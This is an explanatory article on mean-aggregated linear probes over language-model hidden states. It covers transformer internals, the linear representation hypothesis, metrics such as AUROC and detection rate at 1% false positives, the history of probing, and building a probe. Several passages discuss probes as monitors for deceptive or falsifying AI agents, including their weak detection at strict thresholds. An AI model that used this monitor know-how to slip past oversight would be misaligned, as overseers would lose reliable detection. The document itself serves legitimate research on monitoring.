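# Linear probes on averaged hidden states for detecting concepts in language models

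## Hidden states, concepts and linear classifiers

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity without changing the network's weights. Here the network is a language model, which turns each piece of a text into long lists of numbers as it processes the text. The probe uses those numbers to predict whether the text has some property, called a concept, such as a formal tone, toxicity or deception. In practice, the labelled example texts used to train the probe define the concept, so two probes for "toxicity" may detect somewhat different things if their examples differ.

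A language model produces a hidden state, which is a list of numbers, for each token in a text, so a probe that classifies the whole text has to combine these hidden states. A mean-aggregated probe averages them with equal weight. This suits concepts that run through the whole text but tends to miss concepts confined to a few words.

### From a sentence to hidden states

Software first splits a sentence such as "The refund is late." into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. This sentence probably becomes five tokens, one for each word and one for the full stop. The model looks up a starting vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers.

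Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains how a transformer's layers fit together. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream. A layer takes this vector as input, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. At any depth, a token's residual stream is therefore its starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. The vector has the same number of entries at every layer, from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Its value for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so our five-token sentence produces 480 hidden states. People who build probes usually pick one layer, which leaves five hidden states.

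A typical layer has two parts. One processes each token's vector separately, and the other, attention, moves information between tokens. Attention consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head adds W_O Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j to the residual stream of token i, where x_j is the vector for token j, W_V and W_O are matrices, and the weight A_ij sets how much information from token j goes to token i. For example, a head might copy information about "refund" into the vector for "late", so that the hidden state there reflects a late refund and not a late train.

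In a decoder-only model, such as GPT-3 and most modern chat models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the attention weight A_ij is zero whenever token j comes after token i. "The refund is late." and "The refund is here." therefore produce identical hidden states for their first three tokens at every layer. The first token's hidden state depends only on that token, and only the final token's can draw on the whole text. In an encoder such as BERT, every token can draw on the whole text, including the tokens after it.

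This difference matters for anyone who wants a single vector for a text. Agarwal (2026) notes in *PoolBench*, a benchmark of rules for combining hidden states, that BERT's training prepares one special marker position for judgements about the whole sequence, while the training of decoder-only models creates no counterpart. When Agarwal tested the first token's hidden state in three decoder-only models, this rule ranked in the bottom tier, as expected when information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones.

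### Linear classifiers

Given a hidden state h, a linear classifier computes a score

s = w·h + b

where w is a vector of weights as long as h, b is a single number, and the dot product w·h multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), then squeezes the score into a value between 0 and 1 that one can read as a probability. Suppose hidden states had only two entries, with h = (2, −1), w = (0.8, 0.5) and b = −0.3. The score is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8, and p is about 0.69. With a threshold of 0.5 the classifier flags this input. With a threshold of 0.9 it does not.

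The inputs with p = 0.5 form a hyperplane, a flat surface that cuts the space of hidden states in two, and w is perpendicular to it. The score depends only on how far h lies along w, which is why people call w a concept direction.

Logistic regression is the usual way of finding w and b. Given labelled examples, it looks for the values that minimise the total penalty, which is −log p for each positive example and −log(1 − p) for each negative one. The penalty for the input above would be 0.37 if its true label were positive and 1.17 if it were negative. Most implementations also penalise large weights, which is useful with hidden states because they can have more entries than there are training examples. Agarwal, for example, trained on 1,400 passages per concept, while the hidden state of a medium-sized model has several thousand entries. Some hyperplane will then almost always separate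 the training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Accuracy on the training texts is therefore very weak evidence that the classifier works, and the classifier has to be tested on texts that were not used in training.

### Concepts as directions

A linear classifier can work only if the positive and negative examples fall on different sides of a flat surface. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that the hidden states of large networks often separate this way, though there is no obvious reason why they should. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, state it informally as the idea that high-level concepts correspond to directions in a representation space.

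The idea is older than transformers. In 2013, researchers working on word vectors noticed that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", as if the same difference vector represented gender. This pattern was inconsistent. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, report that one well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of an early test of such analogies but under 30% of a larger one. There is much more evidence for modern language models. Probes have found single directions for sentiment, truthfulness, refusal and many other properties, and adding some of these directions to the hidden states changes what the model writes.

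*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) shows, in a simplified mathematical model of language, that training to predict the next token, together with the tendencies of the standard optimisation method, pushes concepts towards linear representations. Lee and colleagues object that this proof covers only the last layer, just before the model chooses its next word. Most probes read earlier layers, where the evidence for linear representations is empirical.

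Whether a linear probe succeeds can depend on how the concept is defined. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on a small GPT model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes that had to distinguish black pieces from white ones in its hidden states reached only 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when the probes had to distinguish the pieces of the player about to move from the opponent's. The hidden states did contain the information in linear form, but relative to the player about to move rather than by color, so a failed probe is weak evidence that a model lacks a concept.

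The hypothesis comes in a strong form (all concepts are linear directions) and a weak form (some are). The strong form looks false. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, and that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles for sums like "two days after Monday". The circle lies in a two-dimensional plane, so no single direction captures it. Researchers still dispute what the circle means. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved a hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B around the circle at constant speed and found that the model's behaviour changed little near each day and quickly in between. Hidden states from ordinary web text also clustered at the seven days and left the gaps empty. They conclude that the model holds seven separate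 states that happen to lie in a circle.

If the seven days of the week lie on a circle, a linear probe for "Monday" can still work well, because a straight line can separate any one of the points from the other six. However, no single direction ranks all seven days in order.

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes a more radical exception. The smallest networks in the experiment, trained to repeat a sequence, marked each token's position by the size of a vector rather than its direction. These were tiny recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, and the larger ones did use linear representations. The result shows that non-linear storage is possible, but it is weak evidence of how common such storage is in large language models.

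*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reaches what seems the right verdict on this evidence: the strong form is almost certainly false for transformer language models, while directions approximate some concepts well over a useful range. A probe needs only the weak form, but needs it for the particular concept, model and layer at hand. One can check this by training a small non-linear network on the same hidden states and seeing whether it does better. Agarwal did so for 17 concepts and flagged six as non-linear in two of the three models, among them toxicity and film-review sentiment. (The list is not wholly reliable. It also includes legal formality and negation, for which the same paper reports that the linear probe did better.)

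Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that "direction" can mean either a displacement v, which someone adds to a hidden state to change the concept, or a probe's weight vector w, which only measures it. The two vectors have the same length but respond differently to a change of coordinates. If every h becomes Ah for some invertible matrix A, the displacement becomes Av, while the probe's weights must become (A⁻¹)ᵀw to give the same scores. So evidence that a vector detects a concept well is not automatically evidence that adding it produces the concept, or the reverse.

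### Many vectors, one verdict

The classifier above takes one vector, of the same fixed length as the weight vector w, and returns one score. But a text has one vector per token, so the sentence about the refund has five and a long letter of complaint might have 400. To judge whether the whole letter is hostile, we have to combine its vectors, or the scores computed from them, into one. This step is called aggregation, or pooling, and there are four main ways to do it.

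- Mean aggregation gives every token equal weight and averages.
- A last-token probe uses only the hidden state of the final token, on the theory that attention has already gathered there whatever matters from the rest of the text.
- Max aggregation scores each token separately and keeps the highest score.
- An attention probe learns from the training texts how much weight each token should get, and classifies the weighted average.

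Terminology varies a little between papers. For instance, *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses "max pooling" to mean taking the largest value of each entry of the hidden state separately, so the resulting vector may not match the hidden state of any single token. According to Agarwal, published work on concept directions has typically used one aggregation rule, most often the last token or the mean, without trying the others. Comparisons between papers then mix the effects of aggregation with those of data, layer and training method.

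### Measuring a probe

The measure of success used to compare these rules can change which probe looks good. In an invented example, a test has 100 positive texts, which contain the concept, and 1,000 negative texts, which do not. The probe gives each text a score, and the number of positive and negative texts it flags depends on the threshold.

| Threshold | Positives flagged | Positives missed | Negatives flagged | Negatives passed | F1 |
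|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | 80 | 10 | 990 | 0.31 |
| Middle | 80 | 20 | 50 | 950 | 0.70 |
| Low | 95 | 5 | 100 | 900 | 0.64 |

The false positive rate is the share of negative texts that the probe flags, which is 1%, 5% and 10% in the three rows. The false negative rate is the share of positive texts that it misses, which is 80%, 20% and 5%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that are positive) and recall (the share of positive texts that the probe flags). It equals 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of flagged positives, FP the number of flagged negatives and FN the number of missed positives.

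F1 depends on the ratio of positive to negative texts. With 10,000 negatives instead of 1,000, the same probe with the same error rates would flag 500 negatives at the middle threshold, and F1 would drop from 0.70 to 0.24.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold or depend on the proportion of positive and negative texts. The curve plots the share of positives flagged against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive text scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), which tests probes for faulty tool calls, favours AUROC for comparing models that make errors at different rates because class imbalance does not affect it.

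Connecting the three thresholds in the table and the two ends of the curve with straight lines gives a high AUROC, about 0.94. Yet at a false positive rate of 1%, the probe finds only 20 of the 100 positives. The AUROC can still be high because false positive rates below 1% take up a hundredth of the plot's width, so they contribute at most 0.01 to the area. A probe that found no positives in that range could still have an AUROC of 0.99.

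For a monitor on a busy service, that narrow range may be the only one that matters. If the service handles a million harmless messages a day, a false positive rate of 10% means 100,000 false alarms, and even 1% means 10,000. Many papers therefore report the detection rate at a fixed false positive rate, often 1%. *Stemma* (2026), a paper on tracing the origins of language models, defines the detection rate at 1% as the highest share of positives flagged at any threshold that keeps the false positive rate at or below 1%.

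The gap also appears in real measurements. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a linear probe for falsification by AI agents, using hidden states from GLM-4.7-Flash as it reprocessed records of Gemini agents' actions. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of the records containing falsification when the threshold was set for 2% false positives, and 18.9% at 1%. Even these figures may overstate its performance, because the false positive rate is per neutral turn while detection is per whole record. If errors were independent, a harmless record of 20 turns would have about an 18% chance of triggering at least one false alarm at the 1% setting.

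Detection results at a single strict threshold are noisy. Agarwal's test sets contain 300 negative passages per concept, so a threshold set at a 1% false positive rate would depend on three of them, and one odd text could noticeably change the result. As a compromise, *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) computes AUROC only over false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, with that axis on a logarithmic scale so that the step from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the step from 1% to 10%.

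## How probing arose and how averaged representations entered it

The mean-aggregated probe combines two ideas that developed separately in the mid-2010s. One was to train a small classifier on a network's internal vectors to find out what information they contain. The other was to represent a sentence or document by the average of its word vectors, which worked surprisingly well for such a crude method. Researchers brought the two together in 2016 by training classifiers on averaged word vectors to see what information survives the averaging. Their aim was to understand the vectors, but several years later researchers began using probes to detect truthfulness or deception in large language models.

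### Classifiers as measuring instruments

By 2016 there were many ways of turning a sentence into a vector. Researchers mostly compared them by their scores on an end task, such as judging whether one sentence contradicts another, but these scores can mislead. *Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks* (Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik, 2016) gives the example of a popular set of sentence pairs in which detecting negation alone identifies 86.4% of the contradictions, so a vector that recorded little more than the presence of "not" would do well on it.

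They proposed testing for one piece of information at a time. To test whether sentence vectors record who did the recommending, for example, we write some sentences in which the professor recommends someone and others that use the same words but have someone else recommending ("the student recommended the professor"). We turn each sentence into a vector, train a logistic regression on some of the vectors, and test it on the rest. The harder sentences include "the professor that liked the school recommended the researcher", which contains the string "the school recommended" even though the professor did the recommending. Both classes use the same vocabulary, so a classifier that sorts new sentences correctly must be using something other than word choice. Neuroscientists had already used a similar method to decode patterns of brain activity.

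Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016), in *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?*, applied the same approach to machine translation. They trained a logistic regression to tell active from passive sentences, using the vector that a neural network computed for each English sentence. Their results showed that what a classifier can find in a network's vectors depends on what the network was trained to do. The classifier did well when the network had learned to translate into French, but when the network had only learned to copy the English sentence, the classifier did no better than always guessing the more common voice.

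The word "probe" for such a classifier owes much to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who worked on networks that classify images. They attached a separate classifier to each of many layers. If h_k is the vector of features at layer k, the probe computes

softmax(W h_k + b)

where W is a matrix, b is a vector, and softmax is the counterpart of the sigmoid for more than two classes. Each probe tries to predict the same label as the network itself, for example "lion". Training changes only W and b, because the software blocks the training signal from flowing back into the network. Alain and Bengio compare the probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once. They kept the probes linear partly because training one is then a convex problem, which means that the optimiser cannot get stuck in a solution that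 is only locally best. A high error therefore reflects the features and not a failed search.

Each layer of such a network computes its output from the previous layer's output, so by the data processing inequality, a deeper layer cannot contain more information about the label than an earlier one. The raw pixels therefore contain at least as much of this information as any layer, yet a linear classifier performs badly on them and well on the last layer. The experiments started from this puzzle, which Alain and Bengio resolve by distinguishing the amount of information from its convenience. For example, the raw bytes of an image file encode a picture of a lion, but only the picture would help a person recognize the danger in time to escape. A linear probe measures convenience by testing how well flat surfaces can divide the classes in a layer's output.

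Alain and Bengio made their main measurements on ResNet-50, a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. After its first block of layers, ResNet-50 holds 256 numbers at each of 28 × 28 positions in the image, about 200,000 in all. A probe that used all of them to predict the 1,000 classes would need about 200 million weights, roughly eight times as many as the whole network has. Alain and Bengio therefore pooled each of the 256 features over all positions, which reduced the probe's input to 256 numbers. This aggregates over positions in an image rather than tokens in a text. They did it to keep the probes small, and they also expected it to reduce overfitting.

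| Blocks of ResNet-50 | Features per probe | Error after the first of these blocks | Error after the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 256 | 94% | 88% |
| 4–7 | 512 | 87% | 76% |
| 8–13 | 1,024 | 77% | 51% |
| 14–16 | 2,048 | 41% | 31% |

The error fell at every block except the eighth, where it rose by one percentage point. Depth must account for much of the improvement, because the error fell steadily within each row of the table, where the number of features stays the same. Some of the improvement might also come from the growing number of features, since a probe with 2,048 inputs can use more information than one with 256. Alain and Bengio found the same gradual trend in Inception v3, another image network, where they kept a random 1,000 features per layer instead of pooling.

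They call this regularity surprising, because training puts direct pressure only on the last layer to separate the classes. The last layer is not necessarily the best place to probe a language model, though. The image probes predicted the same labels that the network was trained to output, so it makes sense that those labels became easier to read towards the output. A language model is trained to output the next token, so whether a text is deceptive may be easier to read in a middle layer.

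An experiment on handwritten digits gave an early warning about interpretation. Alain and Bengio attached probes to a small network before it had learned anything, with all its weights still random. The probe error nevertheless fell from 8% on the input to 2% further in. Random layers can rearrange data in ways that help a linear classifier, so a good probe result at some layer does not show that training put the information there. (Later researchers built systematic controls for this.)

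The probes also exposed a fault that the error at the output would not have revealed. Alain and Bengio deliberately built a network that was much too deep for its task, with 128 layers for recognising handwritten digits, and it failed to train. Training succeeded after they added a connection that carried the input past the first half of the layers. Probes then showed that no useful signal passed through the bypassed layers, even though their weights were not zero.

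Alain and Bengio note that one can train a probe on labels other than the network's own to test any part of a model for information about any chosen factor. Most later work on language models uses probes this way.

### Averages as representations of text

Methods such as word2vec and GloVe assign each word a vector, a list of numbers that is the same in every sentence. The simplest way to get a vector for a whole text is to average its word vectors. Averaging ignores word order, and in the early 2010s most researchers expected methods that use grammar to work better. One such method, the recursive network, combines the words of a sentence step by step along its parse tree.

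Iyyer, Manjunatha and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Unordered Composition Rivals Syntactic Methods for Text Classification*, tested how much of that machinery was necessary. Their baseline computed

z = (1/n) Σ v_i

for a text with word vectors v_1 to v_n, and passed z to logistic regression. With hidden states in place of word vectors, this is a mean-aggregated linear probe, although training also adjusted the word vectors themselves, whereas a probe leaves the model alone. Their own proposal, the deep averaging network, put a few further layers between the average and the classifier.

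On single sentences from film reviews, the plain average classified sentiment as positive or negative with 83.6% accuracy. The deep averaging network reached 86.3%, and a convolutional network, which unlike the other two uses word order, reached 88.1%. One training pass on a finer-grained version of the task took 91, 136 and 2,452 seconds respectively. On whole reviews, the plain average came much closer to the deep averaging network (89.0% against 89.4%). One plausible reason is that a long review repeats its verdict many times, so even a crude average captures it. This evidence is only suggestive, because the sentences and reviews come from different datasets, and a method that learned a separate vector for each paragraph scored 92.6% on the reviews.

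Ignoring grammar can even help when the training texts differ from the test texts. Iyyer and colleagues also trained their deep averaging network to answer quiz questions about history. It got 71.8% right, while a recursive network got 73.7%. When they added sentences from Wikipedia to the training data, the deep averaging network rose to 77.1% and the recursive network only to 73.9%. Quiz questions have unusual grammar ("Identify this British author who ..."), and the recursive network probably could not transfer what it had learned from the Wikipedia sentences.

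Iyyer and colleagues offer evidence for why averaging word vectors works. They trained a logistic regression to separate positive from negative words using the vectors of 3,000 words from a sentiment dictionary, and it classified over 95% of 1,000 new words correctly. If nearly every word's vector already shows whether the word is positive or negative, then averaging the vectors is like taking a vote among the words.

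Averaging word vectors causes errors when words modify each other. The deep averaging network labelled "the movie was not bad" as negative because both "not" and "bad" counted as negative words, and the average does not record that one applies to the other. Grammar-based methods also struggled with such sentences. On 92 review sentences that contained both a negation and the word "but", the deep averaging network chose the correct fine-grained label 53.3% of the time and a deep recursive network 51.1%. The recursive network did better only on the truly positive sentences, by 41.7% to 37.5%, a difference of two sentences out of 48.

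An equal vote also gives "the" as much say as "refund". Arora, Liang and Ma (2017), in *A Simple but Tough-to-Beat Baseline for Sentence Embeddings*, proposed weighting the words by their rarity. In the notation of Ethayarajh (2018), in *Unsupervised Random Walk Sentence Embeddings*, the vector for a text of n words becomes

(1/n) Σ [a / (p(w) + a)] v_w

where p(w) is how often word w occurs in the language at large and a is a small constant. Take a = 0.001. A word that makes up 5% of all text gets a weight of about 0.02, while a word that occurs once in 100,000 gets 0.99, so common words almost drop out of the sum. The formula comes from a model in which a writer produces most words because they fit the current subject and others by chance or because they are common everywhere. A frequent word is therefore weak evidence about the subject. In a second step, the method subtracts from every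 sentence vector its component along the direction that all the sentence vectors share most strongly, on the theory that this direction reflects common words and not content.

This recipe beat more complicated networks on tests of whether two sentences mean similar things. It matters for probing because it weights words unequally without learning from labelled examples. The weights depend only on word frequency, so they are the same whatever one wants to detect. A probe for formality might need the small, common words to which this scheme gives little weight.

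BERT, released in 2018, gave each token a vector that depends on its context, and the question of how to combine these vectors came up again. People wanted a single vector for each sentence because it would make comparisons faster. To find the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences, BERT had to process about 50 million pairs, which took about 65 hours. Computing one vector per sentence and comparing those instead would take seconds. People were already building such vectors by averaging BERT's outputs or by taking the output at a special marker token called CLS (for "classification").

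In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) appear to have been the first to test the quality of these vectors. On seven datasets, they measured how closely the similarity between two sentences' vectors tracked human ratings, with 100 as a perfect score.

| Sentence vector | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marker's output from BERT | 29.2 |
| Mean of BERT's outputs | 54.8 |
| Mean of GloVe word vectors | 61.3 |
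| Sentence-BERT (smaller version), mean | 74.9 |

The mean did far better than the marker's output but worse than an average of GloVe vectors, which don't depend on context. Sentence-BERT addresses this by training BERT further on about a million sentence pairs, labelled for whether one sentence implies or contradicts the other, so that the combined vectors become useful for comparison. Reimers and Gurevych tried three ways of combining the outputs during this training: the mean, the marker, and the maximum of each entry over all tokens. They made the mean the default. According to the textbook *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020), the mean was only slightly better than the other two after this training, even though the marker had done far worse before it.

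The way of combining vectors mattered a great deal before the extra training and very little after it. Someone who builds a probe leaves the model's weights fixed, without any such training, so the choice may matter for probes too. But these scores do not directly predict how well a probe would do. The similarity measure uses every entry of a vector, including entries unrelated to meaning, whereas a trained probe can give those entries a weight near zero. A vector that scores 29 on similarity could still be good enough for a linear classifier.

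### What an average of word vectors retains

In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) averaged the word2vec vectors of the words in Wikipedia sentences and tested how much information about each sentence classifiers could recover from the average. For comparison, they used an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a sentence word by word. They had trained it to compress a sentence into one vector and then reproduce the sentence from that vector. Their classifiers had one hidden layer, so they were not linear probes in the strict sense. Each test used 150,000 training sentences and 25,000 test sentences.

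| Test | Guessing | Averaged word vectors | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long is the sentence (eight ranges)? | 20% | 45–65% | 82–87% |
| Which of two words comes first? | 50% | 70% | up to 91% |

In a third test, the classifier received a sentence's vector and a word's vector and had to decide whether the word occurs in the sentence. The averages did best on this test. With 100 or 300 entries per vector they beat the LSTM by a wide margin, although they did worse with larger vectors. That fits the success of averaging in topic and sentiment classification, which depend mostly on which words are present.

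The other two results are odd because averaging divides by the number of words and ignores their order, so it should remove information about both length and word order.

Adi and colleagues first suspected that certain words are typical of long sentences. They replaced every word with a random one from the dictionary and repeated the test, and accuracy fell only slightly. The real clue was the size of the averaged vector, which shrinks as sentences grow. Suppose each word vector has d entries, and treat the words as independent random draws with mean vector μ and variance σ² in each entry. The average z of n of them then has expected squared length

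E‖z‖² = ‖μ‖² + dσ²/n

because independent deviations partly cancel. If μ is close to zero, a sentence with four times as many words has an average about half as long. In longer sentences the second term becomes small and the size levels off near ‖μ‖, and Adi and colleagues did indeed find that the effect is strongest for short sentences.

In this model, a linear probe could detect little about sentence length, because the expected value of z is μ whatever the number of words. The expected score w·μ + b is therefore the same for short and long sentences, and only the spread of the scores differs. Adi and colleagues' classifiers had a hidden layer, which allowed them to respond to the size of a vector regardless of its direction. A non-linear classifier on averaged vectors may therefore partly measure length, which is worth checking whenever the positive texts are longer than the negative ones.

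The 70% accuracy on word order came mostly from general regularities of English, such as some words tending to come before others, and hardly at all from the averaged sentence vector. The classifier received that vector along with a vector for each of the two words. When Adi and colleagues removed the sentence vector and retrained the classifier on the word pair alone, accuracy dropped by only about three percentage points. When they shuffled the words of every sentence at random, accuracy for the averages fell to 50%, while the LSTM still did well. Without these experiments, the 70% could easily have been mistaken for evidence that averages encode word order.

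Ettinger and colleagues' study had already included a small experiment that avoids this trap. They trained logistic regressions on 1,000 sentences and tested them on 500, using two kinds of averaged word vectors and one recurrent encoder, Skip-Thought. With all three, the classifiers detected whether a sentence contained the word "school" with 100% accuracy. The next task was to decide whether the school was doing something or having something done to it, in sentences that were either active or passive. Accuracy was 91% with Skip-Thought vectors and about 48%, which is chance, with the two averages. An average can record that a sentence is passive, since passive sentences contain words like "was" and "by", but the classifier also needs to know which noun comes first. Two sentences with the same words in a different order have exactly the same average, so no classifier can tell them apart.

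In *What you can cram into a single vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) turned probing experiments into a standard set of ten tests, with closer control over cues that could reveal the answer, such as sentence length and individual words. The tests range from surface properties to the tense of the main verb and the depth of the parse tree. Averaged word vectors again did surprisingly well on several tests, including tense, which the form of a single verb often reveals. They performed near chance at detecting sentences in which two neighbouring words had been swapped.

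These limits apply to averages of fixed word vectors but only partly to averages of hidden states. Attention acts before averaging, so the hidden state for "bad" in "the movie was not bad" can already reflect the "not" before it, and the one for "recommended" can reflect whether the school mentioned before it is giving or receiving the recommendation. Averaging still discards each hidden state's position in the text, but reordering the words changes the hidden states and therefore their average. Whether a linear classifier can use the difference depends on the model and the concept. Context does not automatically make an averaged vector better, since BERT's averages did poorly compared with GloVe's.

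### From diagnosing models to detecting concepts

All these studies used the classifier to learn about the vectors. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2018) moved closer to detecting concepts that a user chooses. To find out whether an image classifier relies on stripes to recognise zebras, a user collects pictures of striped things and random pictures, runs both sets through the network, and trains a linear classifier to separate them by their activations at one layer. The direction this classifier learns for stripes is called the concept activation vector.

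Kim and colleagues then used the vector to test the network's decisions. For each zebra picture, they calculated whether a small step along the stripe direction would raise or lower the network's score for "zebra", and they reported the share of pictures for which the score would rise. They repeated this with directions trained on random sets of pictures to discard results that an arbitrary direction would also produce. This test goes beyond detection, because stripes may be easy to detect at a layer even if the network doesn't use them to recognise zebras. Later monitoring work drew most directly on their way of defining a concept, which was to train a linear classifier on positive and negative examples rather than write a list of rules.

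In 2023, three papers applied this method, or a close variant, to truthfulness in large language models. By then the models could write fluent false statements, so a detector that used their hidden states had practical appeal. The models in these papers are several generations old, so the accuracy figures are mainly of historical interest, but later work followed their choices of which tokens to use.

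In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier to tell short true statements from false ones, using the hidden state of each statement's last token. The statements covered subjects such as cities, animals and chemical elements. The classifier's accuracy on a subject absent from its training data was 71–83%, depending on the model. It had three hidden layers, so it was not a linear probe. Its success showed that the hidden states held information related to truth, but not that a single direction captured it.

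Marks and Tegmark, in *The Geometry of Truth*, argued for a single direction. They worked with similar statements and Llama models, and also used one hidden state per statement, taken at the final full stop. One of their methods does not use logistic regression. It takes the difference between the average hidden state of the true statements and that of the false ones as the concept direction. (This averages over statements, with one token from each, so it is not mean aggregation as the term is used for probes on whole texts.) Directions found on one kind of statement often worked on quite different kinds. They also ran causal tests, changing hidden states along the direction and observing how the model then treated the statement.

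In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues covered honesty and many other concepts, including emotions and the pursuit of power. They used different tokens for different purposes. For a concept present in a text, they placed the text in a prompt that asked the model to consider how much of the concept the text contained, and took the hidden state of the prompt's last token. For a behaviour such as honesty, they had the model respond under contrasting instructions, to be honest or to be dishonest, and collected hidden states from successive tokens of the response. They then took the differences between paired hidden states and found the direction along which these differences varied most. To monitor a new response, they scored every token, so a reader could see at which words the honesty score fell.

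Azaria and Mitchell, like Marks and Tegmark, could probe a single token because they used short statements. A statement that begins "Paris is the capital of" becomes true or false only at its end, where the hidden state can draw on the whole statement. A dishonest answer of several hundred tokens has no such obvious token to probe. Zou and colleagues scored tokens across the whole response, but this left open how to combine hundreds of scores into one verdict. The best-known deception probes of 2025 averaged the scores.

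## Building a mean-aggregated probe step by step

Building and using a mean-aggregated probe takes seven steps.

1. Collect example texts and label each one 1 if it contains the concept and 0 if it does not. Reserve some for choosing a threshold and others for a final test.
2. Run the language model once on each text, leaving its weights unchanged.
3. Store the hidden states h_1 to h_n of the text's tokens at one layer.
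4. Decide which tokens to include, and average their hidden states into one vector, z = (1/n) Σ h_j.
5. Fit the weights w and the constant b to the averaged vectors and labels of the training texts.
6. Compute the score s = w·z + b for the texts reserved for this purpose, and choose a threshold that gives an acceptable balance of errors.
7. For a new text, repeat steps 2 to 4, compute s, and flag the text if s exceeds the threshold.

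The labels need a lot of care, because the probe will learn whatever separates the two sets of texts. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's answers or actions could lead to serious harm. GPT-4o wrote the training examples, and its first attempts relied too heavily on particular words. The researchers therefore had it invent situations and then write varied messages about each one. They also removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could sort by words such as "minor" or "trivial".

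Positive examples may be scarce, for instance if the concept is a model deceiving its users. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, compared keeping all the negative examples with discarding most of them to make the classes equal in size. With one to ten positive examples, keeping all the negatives (1,750 emails in a spam test and 340 answers in an honesty test) raised AUROC by about 0.05 on average for their five best probes. With 50 or more positives, it made almost no difference. For their linear probes, they gave each class equal total weight in the penalty so that the negatives wouldn't outweigh the few positives.

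Choosing the threshold means deciding how bad each kind of error is. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They choose the threshold that minimises a weighted average of error rates on validation data. The weights are 50 for the false positive rate on ordinary traffic, 5 for the false negative rate on each attack dataset, and 2 for the false positive rate on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. One percentage point of false positives on ordinary traffic therefore counts as much as ten points of missed attacks on one dataset.

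Averaging also saves storage. A hidden state of Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 entries, which take about 16 kilobytes at two bytes each. Storing every hidden state from one layer for a 400-token letter takes about 6.5 megabytes, while storing only their average takes about 16 kilobytes. However, if one deletes the individual states, averaging over different tokens requires running the model again.

### Averaging vectors or averaging scores

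Take a text of three tokens whose hidden states have only two entries: h_1 = (2, −1), h_2 = (0, 1) and h_3 = (1, 3). Suppose training has produced w = (0.8, 0.5) and b = −0.3. The average hidden state is (1, 1), so the score is 0.8 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 1.0, and the sigmoid turns this into a probability of about 0.73.

Now compute a token score w·h_j for each token instead. The three token scores are 1.1, 0.5 and 2.3. Their average is 1.3, and adding b gives 1.0 again. This always happens. If h_jk is the k-th entry of the j-th hidden state, then

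w·((1/n) Σ_j h_j) = Σ_k w_k (1/n) Σ_j h_jk = (1/n) Σ_j Σ_k w_k h_jk = (1/n) Σ_j w·h_j

The middle step only reorders a finite sum. The constant b appears once on each side, so it doesn't affect the equality.

A mean-aggregated probe's score can therefore be broken down into contributions from each token. In the example, the third token contributed 2.3 of the 3.9 total. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) built an interface that lets a user paste in a conversation and see a score for every token.

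These scores are easy to misread, though. In one pair of conversations that Bajwa and Poesio show, the assistant gives the same answer word for word, but the system prompt describes it as honest in one and deceptive in the other. Any difference between the two sets of token scores must therefore come from the context. Likewise, a high score at "late" may reflect something three sentences earlier.

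The other consequence is that monitoring takes very little compute. A monitor can keep a running total T of the token scores and a count n. When a new token arrives, it adds w·h to T and 1 to n, and the current score of the text is T/n + b. It doesn't need to store any earlier hidden states.

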